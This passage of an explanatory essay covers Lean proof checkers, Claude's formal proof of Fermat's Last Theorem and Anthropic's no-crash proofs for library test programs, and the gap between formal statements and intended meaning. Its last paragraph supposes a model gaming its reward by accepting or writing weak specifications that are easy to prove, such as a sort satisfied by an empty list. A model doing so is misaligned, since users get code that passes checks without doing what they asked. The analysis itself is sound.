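Mathematics and software allow a much stronger check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates while writing such a proof, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is small and people have verified it separately, so it is virtually impossible for an invalid proof to pass.

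The probability of accepting a wrong answer, b, was crucial for fallible judges, but for a proof checker it is zero for all practical purposes. A model rewarded for passing the check therefore gains nothing from an invalid proof, however persuasive, and further training can't teach it to fool the checker. The reward affects how many theorems the model proves, but confidence that an accepted proof is valid depends only on the checker, regardless of how the model produced the proof.

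Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) shows how much work people can delegate this way. In 11 days, Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate results. People can trust the result without reading those lines, but someone still has to read the statement at the end and confirm that it is Fermat's theorem and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own.

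Fermat's theorem is fairly easy to state formally because it fits in one sentence, but a formal statement can differ from what its author meant. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, because they include no negatives. A provable statement that contains a minus sign may therefore not mean what a mathematician would expect.

In software the gap is wider, because "works correctly" has no standard definition. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs that feed data into these libraries. The proofs show that each program finishes without a crash,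 a memory error or a failed internal check for any input under 64 megabytes.

That rules out a whole class of security holes for every permitted input, which testing could not do. It doesn't show that the libraries give the right results. A calendar function that returns the wrong date could pass, as long as it didn't crash. The proofs also rely on a mathematical model of a particular type of chip and of the Linux operating system, and they don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never use.

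Proving that a program does what its users want requires a fuller formal statement of what the program should do, and that statement is easy to get wrong. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting function and a proof that its output is always in order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list is never out of order. The developer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Rewarding a model only for passing the check does not encourage it to point out the omission, and if the model also writes the formal statement, the reward favors statements that are easy to prove.
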